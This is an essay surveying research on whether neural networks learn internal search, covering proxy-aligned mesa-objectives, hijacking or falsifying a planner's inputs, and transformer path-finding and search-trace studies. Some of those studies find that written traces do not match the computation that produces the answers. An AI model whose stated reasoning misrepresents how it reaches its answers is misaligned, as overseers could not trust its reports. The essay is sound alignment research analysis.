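Both the safety argument and Wentworth's proposal concern networks that search. In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that training is unlikely to produce such networks. He objects that the argument from compression ignores the computation and memory that search requires. A network has a fixed amount of both, and what it uses for search it can't use for a better direct response. Gradient descent also doesn't select strongly for short programs, so the result might be a loose collection of heuristics.

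Wentworth replies that this objection assumes a crude search that proposes complete solutions and discards the bad ones. A* instead finds routes to intermediate points and uses estimates to decide which of them to extend. This can save a lot of work. In a graph of 20 nodes with an edge between every pair, about 17 quadrillion routes connect two given nodes without visiting any node twice, but breadth-first search needs to look at each of the 190 edges at most twice.

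Vendrov answered that on realistic problems A* still typically evaluates millions of candidates, while a person might consider a few dozen. He also found it strange that Wentworth's definition of search seemed to include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations without trying any candidates. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what "search" means. The rest is about whether a network can do the required computation, which depends on the task. Small graphs require few steps, though a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in which to take them.

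If a path-finder turns out to be a bundle of heuristics, it has no search to redirect, but like Barnett's spacecraft it could still go wrong. Some researchers call it *selection* when a system chooses among several candidates, and *control* when it steers towards a result without comparing plans, as a thermostat does when it turns a heater on and off.

### Fixed, correct and harmless

The view that such a search is safe conflates three claims, none of which implies another: that no one can hijack the search, that it has the right criterion, and that it can do little harm.

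A path-finder that always counts edges may be impossible to hijack, but it has the wrong criterion if its designers wanted the path with the lowest total weight. It can also do a great deal of harm if a city uses it to route ambulances, with driving times as the weights. A planner with the right criterion is easy to hijack if it keeps that criterion in a settings file that any employee can edit. Even if no one edits the file, a smuggler can use the planner's correct routes as well as a courier can. A puzzle app that draws paths on a screen can do little harm, even if its criterion is wrong and any player can change it.

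A fixed objective is also harder to correct. Wentworth's method for correcting a wrong objective requires a search that accepts a new one. If the search has no place for a new objective, neither an attacker nor the designers can insert one, so the designers have to retrain the network or work around it.

One way to work around a fixed objective is to change the input. Suppose a network counts edges, but its designers need the lowest total weight. They can replace each edge of weight 5 with a chain of five edges by adding four nodes. If S-A-T has two edges of weight 5 and S-B-C-T has three edges of weight 1, S-A-T becomes ten edges long, while S-B-C-T still has three. A network that counts edges will then pick the route with the lowest total weight, provided it can handle the larger graph. A user who wants to avoid node 5 can also leave it out of the list of edges. The network's criterion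 stays the same in both cases, but its inputs now differ from those it was trained on.

An attacker can also change the answer by falsifying the input. On the original version of this graph, a search for the lowest total weight returns S-B-C-T, with a total of 3. If someone falsely reports a weight of 20 for the edge from C to T, the total for that route rises to 22, and the search returns S-A-T, with a total of 10. A fixed criterion even makes the effect of such tampering easy to predict. The second step of the safety argument therefore shows at most that users can't change the criterion through the prompt, but they may still be able to control the answers.

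### What a wrong criterion can do

The fourth step is plausible for a closed task, where the network's only effect is its answer and someone else decides what to do with it. A path-finder with a wrong criterion won't try to copy itself or acquire money, because it can't represent either. But it will give a wrong answer on every input where its criterion and the right one lead to different results.

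Suppose a routing service answers a million requests a day, and in 2% of them the route with the fewest edges isn't the one with the lowest total weight. A network that counts edges will give 20,000 wrong answers a day. If it instead made independent random mistakes in 2% of its answers, the service could run it three times on each request and take the majority answer. The majority would be wrong only when at least two runs were, which happens in about 0.12% of cases. Voting doesn't help when the network counts edges, because all three runs return the same wrong route. A second network that also learned to count edges would agree with them, so agreement between networks is weak evidence that an answer is right.

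A task also stops being closed if the answers affect later inputs. A navigation service sends drivers down certain streets, which slows the traffic there and changes the weights in the next graph. The network doesn't plan this, since it treats each graph separately, but it can still make congestion worse. Drexler expects this kind of problem from combinations of components, and looking at the path-finder alone wouldn't reveal it.

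### Checking the answers

Checking every answer would catch many of these errors, but the work needed for a check depends on the task. A completed Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, which makes 27 groups of nine cells. To check the grid, a program reads 243 digits, looks for repeats within each group and confirms that the clues are unchanged. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so a grid that passes must be that solution.

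A program can check a path by confirming that it starts and ends at the right nodes and that every step is an edge in the graph, which takes *k* lookups for a path with *k* edges. This shows that the path is valid, but not that it is the best one, since S-A-T is valid too. The simplest way to check for a better path is to run a hand-written uniform-cost search and compare the costs, but doing this for every answer would make the network unnecessary.

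Another way is to use a certificate, a set of numbers that proves a path is optimal. It assigns a number *d*(*v*) to every node *v*, with *d*(S) = 0, such that every edge from a node *u* to a node *v* with weight *w* satisfies

*d*(*v*) ≤ *d*(*u*) + *w*.

Adding up these inequalities along any route from S to T shows that the route's length is at least *d*(T), so a path of length exactly *d*(T) must be the shortest. In the graph where S-A-T has length 10 and S-B-C-T has length 3, the numbers 0, 5, 1, 2 and 3 for S, A, B, C and T satisfy the condition on every edge and prove that S-B-C-T is the shortest path. S-A-T can't have a certificate, because it would need *d*(T) to be 10 and the edges of the other route keep *d*(T) at 3 or below. Checking a certificate takes one pass over the edges, but a network that outputs only a path doesn't produce the numbers to check.

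In Sokoban, a program can check a solution by replaying its moves, but proving that no shorter solution exists can take far more work. A ten-by-ten level with walls around the outside has at most 64 squares of floor. Four boxes can stand on them in 635,376 ways, leaving 60 squares for the player, so there are up to about 38 million positions. A computer can search that many, but this takes much more work than replaying a 40-move solution, and the number of positions grows quickly on larger levels with more boxes.

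The checker also needs a criterion, and its designers can choose the wrong one. If they check paths by counting edges, S-A-T passes.

### Where the two views part

Neither view requires a path-finder to make plans about the outside world, and under both, its users can't type in a new criterion. The views differ on whether training on one task settles which criterion the network learns. On the safety view it does, because the task supplies the criterion. Hubinger and colleagues hold that the training examples can fit several criteria. Both views assume that the network has a criterion. If it has only a bundle of heuristics, there may be no criterion to compare with the base objective or to redirect.

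They also differ on what it means to say the target can't be changed. The prompt can't specify a new criterion, but editing the network's activations or weights might replace the old one. If so, the search is less secure than proponents of the safety view assume, but a wrong criterion would be easier to fix.

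## What transformers trained on graph paths compute

Three research groups have looked inside small transformers trained from scratch on graphs, and their results differ on whether these networks contain a criterion for choosing between paths.

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, here node names and separators. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, and in every layer units called attention heads copy information from one position to another. The network then uses the embedding at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Every transformer ranks next tokens this way, including those that do no search, so whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on what it computes before the ranking.

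### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in binary trees, in which every node has at most two children. Each prompt listed the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root. The network had to output the path from the root to the goal, which was always a leaf (a node without children). It had six layers with one attention head each, and after training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It can't have memorized the answers, since there are about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size.

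The network works backwards from the goal:

1. In the first layer, the head copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child, so that this position holds the whole edge. The head also copies the goal to the last position.
2. In the second layer, the head finds the edge whose child is the goal and copies its parent to the last position.
3. Each later layer does the same with the node it has just received, which takes it one level further up.

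Suppose the tree contains the edges S→A, A→C and C→T, and the goal is T. The second layer finds C, the third finds A and the fourth finds S. S is the root, so the next node to output is A, which is just below S on the path. Five layers remain after the first, so the network can climb at most five edges this way.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output on one tree with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the height where the head should be. If the head carries only that node's identity, the swap should not reduce performance. For goals up to five edges away, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This is strong evidence for the account, because the two trees could differ in everything else.

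For more distant goals, the network also climbs from other nodes. It does this at positions that hold nothing useful of their own, such as commas, and starts before the goal appears in the prompt. If one of these positions holds the chain A-E-B and the last position holds B-C-T, the network can join them at B. Replacing the contents of these positions had no effect for goals up to four edges away and very little at five, but changed the output considerably for goals farther away.

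As a fallback, the heads in the last two layers raise the logits of any of the current node's children that have children themselves. When the goal is more than one edge away, a leaf can't lead to it, so this removes only wrong answers. But if both children have children, the heads raise both logits, which doesn't determine which child is correct.

None of this involves comparing routes. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the climb never branches. The network prepares several partial chains, but it joins those that overlap and doesn't rank them. Only the fallback resembles a criterion, and it ranks individual nodes by a simple feature.

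The task didn't require a criterion for choosing between paths, such as length, either, because a tree has exactly one path between any two nodes. In a graph where two edges lead into the same node, an attention head that looks up parents would find two matches, and training on trees gives it no rule for choosing between them.

The training prompts listed edges in random order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed only prompts that listed them from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggest that the network uses similar mechanisms for other orders.

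### Merging sets of reachable vertices

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used graphs that do offer a choice between routes. They were directed acyclic graphs, which have one-way edges and no loops but can have dead ends and several routes to the same vertex (node). The network received the edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and had to output the next vertex on a path to the goal.

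The choice of training graphs strongly affected how reliably a network could search. Saparov and colleagues measured a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search from the start to find the goal. Random graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them was unreliable at larger lookaheads, even ones it had seen in training, such as five.

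They therefore built a "balanced" set of graphs. Each began as a chain of *L* edges from start to goal, with other branches of at least the same length leaving the start. They then added vertices and edges to make it harder to guess the answer from features such as the number of edges at a vertex. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples, with up to 41 vertices each, was almost perfect on all the kinds of graph they tested. When the training examples had lookaheads of up to 12, the network also solved graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but not larger ones.

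According to Saparov and colleagues, the embedding of each vertex stores the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. On a chain of vertices numbered in order, vertex 1 might first store {1, 2} and vertex 2 store {2, 3}. In the next layer, vertex 1 copies from vertex 2 and stores {1, 2, 3}, while vertex 3 stores {3, 4, 5} in the same way. Vertex 1 can then merge its set with vertex 3's to get {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. The distance covered can double with each layer, here from one step to two and then four. The network does this for all vertices at once, and could also do it backwards, storing the vertices from which each one can be reached.

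To find this mechanism, the researchers changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes lowered the logit of the network's answer. They then altered the input to see which vertices and positions each important copying step depended on. From these results they reconstructed the flow of information for 2,000 inputs, and counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges led to the answer. The mechanism explained almost all the inputs in the trained networks but not in an untrained one.

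These are causal tests of the individual steps, but they test the whole explanation less strongly than Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps between trees, because the procedure discards copying steps that don't fit the expected pattern. An input can therefore count as explained even if some other computation also affects the answer. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics on some examples.

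The networks also became much harder to train as the graphs grew. With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of 14 training runs that reached 99.5% accuracy fell almost to zero on the largest graphs. Adding parameters didn't solve this. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks made faster early progress, but their size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to find the full solution. Letting the network write out intermediate steps, as in depth-first search, didn't solve the problem either. All these networks were small, and Saparov and colleagues don't rule out that much larger ones would behave differently.

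The stored sets are facts about the graph. To choose the next vertex, the network only has to check which neighbour of the start can reach the goal. This yes-or-no test doesn't rank two routes that both reach the goal.

Yet the training loss does favour some routes over others. Where a graph had several paths to the goal, Saparov and colleagues picked one at random as the correct answer for that example. Suppose one path begins with A and three begin with B. To minimize the expected loss, the network should give A a probability of 25% and B 75%, even if the path through A is the shortest. The base objective therefore rewards a preference for neighbours with many paths to the goal, which isn't part of the task as described. The reachable sets don't include the number of paths, so a network that used only these sets couldn't follow that preference exactly. The reported accuracy counts any path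 to the goal as correct, so it doesn't show which neighbour the networks prefer.

### Moving towards the target by spectral distance

Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained transformers to find paths with the fewest edges. Their graphs had 3 to 10 nodes, two-way edges and any number of loops. They trained on about a million examples and tested on about 500,000 whose graphs did not occur in training, shuffling the edges and renaming the nodes throughout. Transformers with only two layers reached an accuracy of 99.42%, while those with one layer did not learn the task.

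Two layers would allow only one step of the climb that Brinkmann and colleagues describe, so these networks must do something else. Cohen and colleagues propose that the first layer gives every edge a location in an abstract space, and the second moves towards the target in that space. The locations come from the *line graph*, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint.

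For a graph with adjacency matrix *A* (1 where two nodes are connected, 0 elsewhere) and a diagonal matrix *D* of the number of neighbours each node has, the normalized Laplacian is

*L̄* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2).

The normalized Laplacian of a graph is a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(*dᵢdⱼ*) where nodes *i* and *j* are connected, and 0 elsewhere. *dᵢ* is the number of neighbours of node *i*. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per node, that the matrix multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to give nearby nodes similar numbers. The line graph has one node for each edge of the original graph, so the *k* eigenvectors of its Laplacian with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each original edge *k* coordinates.

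Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Spectral Line Navigation. After computing the coordinates, it starts at the source and repeats three steps until it reaches the target:

1. Collect the edges that contain the current node and the edges that contain the target.
2. Compute the straight-line distance between the coordinates of every edge in the first group and every edge in the second.
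3. Take the edge at the current node that belongs to the closest pair, and move to its other end.

The graph with the routes S-A-T and S-B-C-T, now without weights, is small enough to work out by hand. Its five edges form a ring, so its line graph is also a ring of five. The two smallest non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so it makes sense to use both eigenvectors. They place the edges at the corners of a regular pentagon, where edges that share a node are 0.74 apart and all other pairs are 1.20 apart. At S, the edge SA is 0.74 from AT, while SB is 1.20 from both edges at T, so the algorithm moves to A. AT is one of the target's edges, so the algorithm then moves to T.

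### Where spectral distance and path length disagree

The algorithm uses closeness in the coordinates as its criterion and never counts edges, so spectral distance is a possible proxy for path length. How well this proxy works depends on *k*, as a simple graph shows.

Take seven nodes in a row, numbered 1 to 7, and ask for the path from 2 to 4. The only path is 2-3-4. With *k* = 1, the coordinates of the first four edges are as follows:

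| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.447 | 0.512 | 0.195 | −0.195 |

The nearest edge at the target is 3–4. Edge 1–2 is 0.25 away from it and edge 2–3 is 0.32 away, so the algorithm moves to node 1, a dead end. The normalization causes this by multiplying each coordinate by the square root of the edge's number of neighbours in the line graph. The edge at the end of the row has only one neighbour, which pulls its coordinate towards zero.

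With *k* = 2, the distances to the nearest target edge become 0.99 from 1–2 and 0.77 from 2–3, and the algorithm correctly moves to node 3. But adding more coordinates doesn't always help. If *k* includes every non-zero eigenvalue, the squared distance between two different edges *i* and *j* is

2 − (√*dᵢ* − √*dⱼ*)² / Σ*d*,

where Σ*d* is the sum of *d* over all the edges. This depends only on how many neighbours the two edges have, and no longer on how far apart they are. For the seven nodes in a row, edge 1–2 is then 1.408 from the target's edges and 2–3 is 1.414 from them, so the algorithm again moves to node 1.

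Spectral Line Navigation reached 99.32% accuracy on the test set. A single coordinate was enough for roughly 80% of the graphs, and Cohen and colleagues increased *k* for the others. They describe the result as the *k* needed to find the shortest path, so they appear to have adjusted *k* for each graph using the correct answer, which the network does not have. If so, the 99.32% measures how often some value of *k* works, which is easier to achieve than the same accuracy with one fixed *k*.

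### Whether the network uses this algorithm

In the second layer, some attention heads focus on edges that contain the current node, and others on edges that contain the target. The algorithm compares these two groups of edges, so this pattern is evidence that the transformer uses it. In the network with four heads, one head's average attention was 0.75 on edges at the current node and 0.029 on other edges.

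The other piece of evidence comes from the edge embeddings after the first layer. Cohen and colleagues reduced these to their main directions of variation, measured the distances between edges, and compared these distances with those from the line graph. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. For networks with one, two or four heads, the best match used four directions and four eigenvectors and scored between 0.907 and 0.928. For the network with eight heads, the best match scored 0.826.

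A high correlation doesn't show that the network uses these distances to choose its next node. Edges that are close in the graph are usually close in spectral distance, so a network that stored ordinary path lengths might also produce a high correlation. Unlike Taufeeque and colleagues, who altered the Sokoban network's activations, Cohen and colleagues didn't alter the embeddings to see whether the output changed.

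Cohen and colleagues also varied the network's width, which is how many numbers each embedding contains. They reasoned that the width must exceed the number of edges in the graph for the network to represent the whole Laplacian. A graph of 10 nodes has up to 45 edges, and networks with a width of 64 learned the task while one with a width of 32 did not. The narrow network did learn when graphs had at most 25 edges, but failed at 35. These results fit the prediction, though a narrow network could also have trouble with other methods that must keep track of many edges.

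The network's errors are also consistent with the spectral explanation but do not confirm it. They clustered in cases where the network gave substantial probability to paths only slightly longer than the shortest. A network using approximate distances would confuse such paths, but so would one that counted edges with some noise. In these cases, Cohen and colleagues averaged the lengths of the too-long paths among the ten that the network rated most probable. This average describes the network's likely mistakes and only indirectly measures how many near-shortest paths the graph contains.

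The similar accuracy also doesn't show that the network and the algorithm make the same mistakes. On 500,000 examples, 99.42% accuracy leaves about 2,900 errors and 99.32% leaves about 3,400. If the errors were unrelated, both would get about 20 of the same examples wrong. If the network ran the algorithm, the algorithm should fail on most of the examples the network gets wrong. Cohen and colleagues don't report the overlap, although the workshop abstract of *Spectral Journey* calls the learned algorithm "completely interpretable".

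A better comparison would fix *k* at 4, where the correlation was highest for most of the networks, and check whether the network and the algorithm fail on the same prompts. Researchers could also move one edge's embedding closer to the target's edges along those four directions. If the network then output that edge even though it leads away from the target, this would be good evidence that it selects edges by spectral distance.

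### Related results

A network can apparently acquire a preference for short paths without training on shortest paths. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, found that their path-finding model preferred the shortest path when several were possible. Cohen and colleagues say this model was trained to find any path, and that its algorithm is very similar to their own but uses distances between nodes instead of edges. Moving to the node closest to the target tends to produce short paths, so the preference may be a side effect of the algorithm.

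Spectral coordinates can also arise without training on paths. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorize the edges of one fixed graph. The node embeddings came to reflect distances across the whole graph, even between nodes that never occurred together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues connect this arrangement to the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. Their result makes it more plausible that a transformer would learn such coordinates, but it doesn't confirm Cohen and colleagues' explanation, because Cohen and colleagues' networks receive a new graph in every prompt and would have to compute the coordinates each time.

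Shin, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, found signs of a different method in a transformer trained to predict the length of the shortest path. Early heads compute which nodes are connected, and one head in the middle of the network performs something like breadth-first search. Their evidence includes causal interventions. Such a network has to represent path length because that is its output, but it doesn't have to select a path. The result shows that a transformer can handle shortest paths in more than one way.

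The main support for path merging is theoretical. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a transformer with *k* layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead for any *k* of at least 3, which is 9 steps for six layers and 33 for eight. The doubling matches the mechanism that Saparov and colleagues found. But this part of the proof uses weights constructed by hand, so it doesn't show that training produces such weights.

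A network may not learn a general algorithm if some training graphs exceed its capacity. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports that a network with *L* layers can decide whether two nodes are connected by paths of up to 3^*L* edges. One-layer networks learned the general algorithm best when the training graphs included some at the limit of three edges but none beyond it. When some training graphs needed four, the networks began to rely on a heuristic. This resembles the tree network's fallback for distant goals, since in both cases depth limits what the network can compute exactly and training on harder examples rewards guessing.

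*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a network that may not select for the shortest path, even though it was trained to. The network was trained on shortest paths of three to five edges but also produced correct paths of more than ten. The paper suggests that it favours high-probability paths over strictly shortest ones, in which case probability would be a proxy for shortness. But a path that long can still be the shortest available, so the claim needs cases in which the network chose a longer path when a shorter one existed.

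### Whether any of these networks is a mesa-optimizer

A mesa-optimizer must compare options by an objective represented inside it. The three proposed mechanisms differ in how close they come to this.

| | Brinkmann and colleagues | Saparov and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network stores | chains of parents | the vertices each vertex can reach | coordinates for each edge |
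| What it compares | nothing, except children in the fallback | whether each neighbour can reach the goal | distances to the target's edges |
| Internal score | none for routes | yes or no | spectral distance |
| Main evidence | swapping activations between trees | changing attention weights and inputs | correlations and attention patterns |

The tree network doesn't meet the definition because it follows a chain of facts to the only possible answer, and its fallback sorts nodes without evaluating where they lead.

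Path merging is harder to classify. A yes-or-no test can count as an objective with two values, and the network applies it to several possible next vertices. But most of the network's computation derives facts about the whole graph, including vertices that have nothing to do with the goal. Calling the network a mesa-optimizer adds little, because the test is whether the goal can be reached.

Spectral Line Navigation fits the definition best, because it gives each of several options a numerical score and takes the lowest. Its score differs from the base objective, as the example of seven nodes in a row shows, so a network that used it would be a proxy-aligned mesa-optimizer. The network would be a very limited one, since it would compare only options for the next edge and never develop a whole route. The method wouldn't count as search under Taufeeque and colleagues' narrower definition, which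 requires generating and comparing full or partial plans.

The mechanism closest to a mesa-optimizer has the weakest evidence, because the claim that Cohen and colleagues' networks choose by spectral distance rests on correlations. Brinkmann and colleagues have the best causal evidence, but their network has no criterion for choosing between routes. None of these path-finders is therefore a confirmed example of a wrong mesa-objective. These results also weaken the claim that the task supplies the right criterion, since two of the three networks may have learned to find paths without any criterion for ranking them.

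## What networks trained on search traces learn

The path-finding networks that Brinkmann, Saparov and Cohen studied learned from correct answers, without being shown how to find them. Other researchers run a hand-written solver on each problem, record every step, including dead ends, and train a transformer to write out this record, called a search trace, before its answer. This gives the network a complete search to copy, and it may also copy the solver's criterion.

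### What the loss rewards

If *x* is the problem and *y*₁ to *yₘ* are the tokens of the trace and the answer, training minimizes

−Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁),

where the sum runs over all *m* tokens. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to whatever the solver wrote next. The base objective is therefore to predict the solver, and short paths matter only because the solver finds them. If an estimate that overstates the remaining distance leads A* to a longer path, the loss rewards the network for returning the same one.

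A transformer reads its own output as it generates, so it can carry out the search in the text. The written trace then stores the frontier, and the network only has to compute one step at a time. But the network might instead work out the answer in its activations and write the trace only because training rewards it. A correct answer is consistent with either process or a mixture of the two.

To predict an A* solver's steps on new problems, a network needs something like a criterion for choosing which node to expand next. The solver picks the frontier node with the lowest sum of path cost so far and estimated remaining cost. The network could compare these sums or use a shortcut that usually picks the same node.

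### Searchformer

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on traces of A\* solving mazes and Sokoban levels. In these traces, `create 0 1 c1 c2` means that the solver added the square (0, 1) to its frontier, with a cost of 1 from the start and an estimated cost of 2 to the goal. A `close` entry means that the solver explored the square. In a three-by-three example, the frontier at one point holds (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with a cost of 2 and an estimate of 1, so A\* may explore either. The solver explores (0, 0) and finds the goal next to it. The trace ends with the plan, a list of the squares on the path.

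When the solver broke such ties by a fixed rule, the networks reproduced its output exactly for more than 90% of the test mazes, even though the traces were thousands of tokens long. They also found optimal plans more often than larger networks trained only on plans, despite training on a tenth as many examples.

The Sokoban levels had seven-by-seven grids and two boxes. For each of 200 test levels, the researchers sampled 64 answers and checked whether any contained an optimal plan.

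| Training | Parameters | Levels solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| plans only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| plans only | 757 million | 92.2% |
| A* traces and plans | 45 million | 90.8% |
| the same, after three rounds of selecting shorter traces | 45 million | 93.7% |

Training on search traces clearly helped the small network. In the end, it solved three more of the 200 levels than the much larger network, a difference within the margin of error.

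### Selecting shorter traces

Searchformer is the name for the network after the last stage in the table, in which it learns from its own output:

1. The network first learns from a solver that breaks ties at random, so that it can write different traces for the same level.
2. It writes 32 traces for each training level. The researchers keep the shortest if it ends in an optimal plan and is shorter than the original trace. Otherwise they keep the original.
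3. The network trains for another 10,000 steps on the new collection, and the process starts again.

After three rounds, the traces that led to optimal plans were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

This stage selects training traces for brevity, but the loss still rewards only predicting the next token. The network can therefore learn to write shorter traces without representing their length anywhere.

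Lehnert and colleagues divided the loss on each example by its length to emphasize short ones, so even the first stage wasn't pure imitation. Suppose the solver produces a trace of 1,000 tokens and one of 2,000 tokens equally often for the same level. At the point where they diverge, the short trace has twice the weight, so the loss is lowest when the network gives it a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The weighting had little visible effect, since the average length still matched that of A* before the selection began.

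The selection checks the plan and the length, but not whether the steps form a valid search. With estimates like those used for the mazes, A* has to explore every node it reaches whose total is below the cost of the best path, because a better path might run through it. A trace can be shorter than usual because the solver happened to break ties well, or because it skipped some of these nodes. Either kind passes the filter if its plan is optimal. A network that learned to skip nodes would sometimes miss the best plan, but the results on the test levels show no sign of this. The share solved optimally rose to 93.5% in the first round and stayed about the same in the next two, while the traces kept getting shorter.

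*Stream of Search* (Gandhi et al., 2024) similarly trained a transformer on written searches for solutions to arithmetic problems, including mistakes and backtracking. Both systems are now mainly of historical interest. Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer, learned from traces with parts removed. Large reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 then popularized a different method, reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer and usually doesn't directly reward or penalize the text before it.

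### Traces from the wrong maze

If a network uses the search it writes out to find its path, training it on traces from unrelated mazes should ruin its answers. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Some networks received correct A* traces. For others, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze kept its own correct plan but came with the search from a different maze, with different walls, start and goal.

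One set of training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and another from Searchformer's method, which allows loops. The tests also included cave-like mazes made by a random walk. The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes for which the network wrote a valid path to the goal.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
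| Wilson | Wilson | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Wilson | caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer-style | Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Searchformer-style | caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A network trained on plans for Wilson mazes, without traces, solved 10.0% of them, so even irrelevant traces helped a great deal. Correct traces did better than irrelevant ones in only one of the ten combinations of training and test mazes.

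A network trained on traces swapped between mazes writes a search whose costs and estimates lead to a goal in a different maze, then gives a path to the goal in the prompt. Inferring the network's target from its trace would therefore give the wrong square. This network learned to write irrelevant traces, so its behavior doesn't show that every trace is irrelevant. But it does show that high accuracy isn't evidence that a network uses its trace.

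The networks trained on correct traces also produced plans that did not follow from their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues built a checker that replays each trace and reports the first illegal step. For the network trained on Wilson mazes, 42.6% of responses across all the tests had no error. In another 8.2%, every step was legal but the plan differed from the one the steps lead to, so the plan did not match the trace in about one in six responses with legal traces. The original Searchformer networks also produced a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces.

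Reinforcement learning on the answers can widen this gap. On the mazes with loops, this training raised the accuracy of the correct-trace network from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Even a valid trace is little evidence of which criterion the network uses. The checker tests whether each explored square was on the frontier, but it doesn't count exploring a square when another had a lower total as an error, so a trace that always explored the frontier square with the highest total could pass. The researchers also didn't check whether plans were the shortest, and in a maze without loops only one route doesn't double back. These experiments therefore test whether the network follows its written search, but not whether it prefers short paths.

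The result is also weaker for a pretrained network. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, it scored 99.3% on one type of loop-free maze after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after plans alone. Swapped traces did worse than plans alone on four of the five types of maze, by margins that ranged from slight to large. Swapped traces may therefore help only a network that has to learn the task from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues treat the experiment as support for their result, because the model did far better after fine-tuning on swapped traces than before.

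It is unclear why search traces help. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning. In one experiment, swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them restored it to at least its original level. Another possibility is that the extra tokens provide working space. The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues stored partial chains at commas, so a transformer can compute at positions whose text is unrelated to the computation.

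### A Sudoku network that copies a solver

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it computes what its trace describes. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, examined the activations of an eight-layer transformer trained on a solver's traces for 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The solver first fills every cell that has only one possible digit. If no such cell exists, it looks for a digit with only one possible place in a row, column or box. If that fails too, it guesses a digit in a cell with the fewest options and backtracks if the guess leads to a contradiction. The traces mark the start of each guess and each failure. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

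Linear probes on the middle layers detected almost perfectly whether a given row, column or box contained a given digit, across all 27 × 9 = 243 combinations. Probes for the digit in a given cell were only about 80% accurate. This makes sense because a digit can go in an empty cell exactly when it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so the network doesn't need to represent where in the row the digit is.

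Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three claims by causal intervention:

- *The network uses these facts.* On 300 boards, they changed the activations so that the digit the network was about to place read as already present in the cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases.
- *Some attention heads enforce the rules locally.* They replaced the output of three heads with its average. Illegal placements became more likely in the part of the grid that each head attended to, and slightly less likely in a similar part elsewhere.
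- *A few neurons commit the network to forced cells.* In the last layer, 91 neurons respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Switching off a cell's neurons lowered the probability of the right placement by 0.59 on average, on boards with a second forced cell whose score barely changed.

These neurons raise the scores of all nine digits for their cell by about the same amount. Earlier layers have usually ranked the right digit first, so the neurons mostly affect which cell the network fills next. The solver always fills forced cells first, though the rules of Sudoku don't require it, so the network seems to have copied part of the order in which the solver fills cells.

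However, the analysis covers the solver's deductions but not its guessing and backtracking, which are its search steps. The solver doesn't compare solutions when it fills a forced cell.

### Deciding when to backtrack

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, studied the decision that the Sudoku analysis left out. Their main task, 3-SAT, is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. For example, a clause might hold if at least one of these is true: *v*₁ is false, *v*₂ is true or *v*₃ is false. If *v*₁ is true and *v*₂ is false, setting *v*₃ to true breaks the clause, and the solver has to backtrack. An ordinary program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote any contradiction into the trace. The network only had to choose the next variable and value, or backtrack.

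Whether a search should backtrack depends only on its current state, because two searches that reach the same state have the same options left. Training on a growing trace doesn't force the network to decide from the current state alone, because the input also includes earlier steps, and a rule that uses them may predict the solver's next step just as well.

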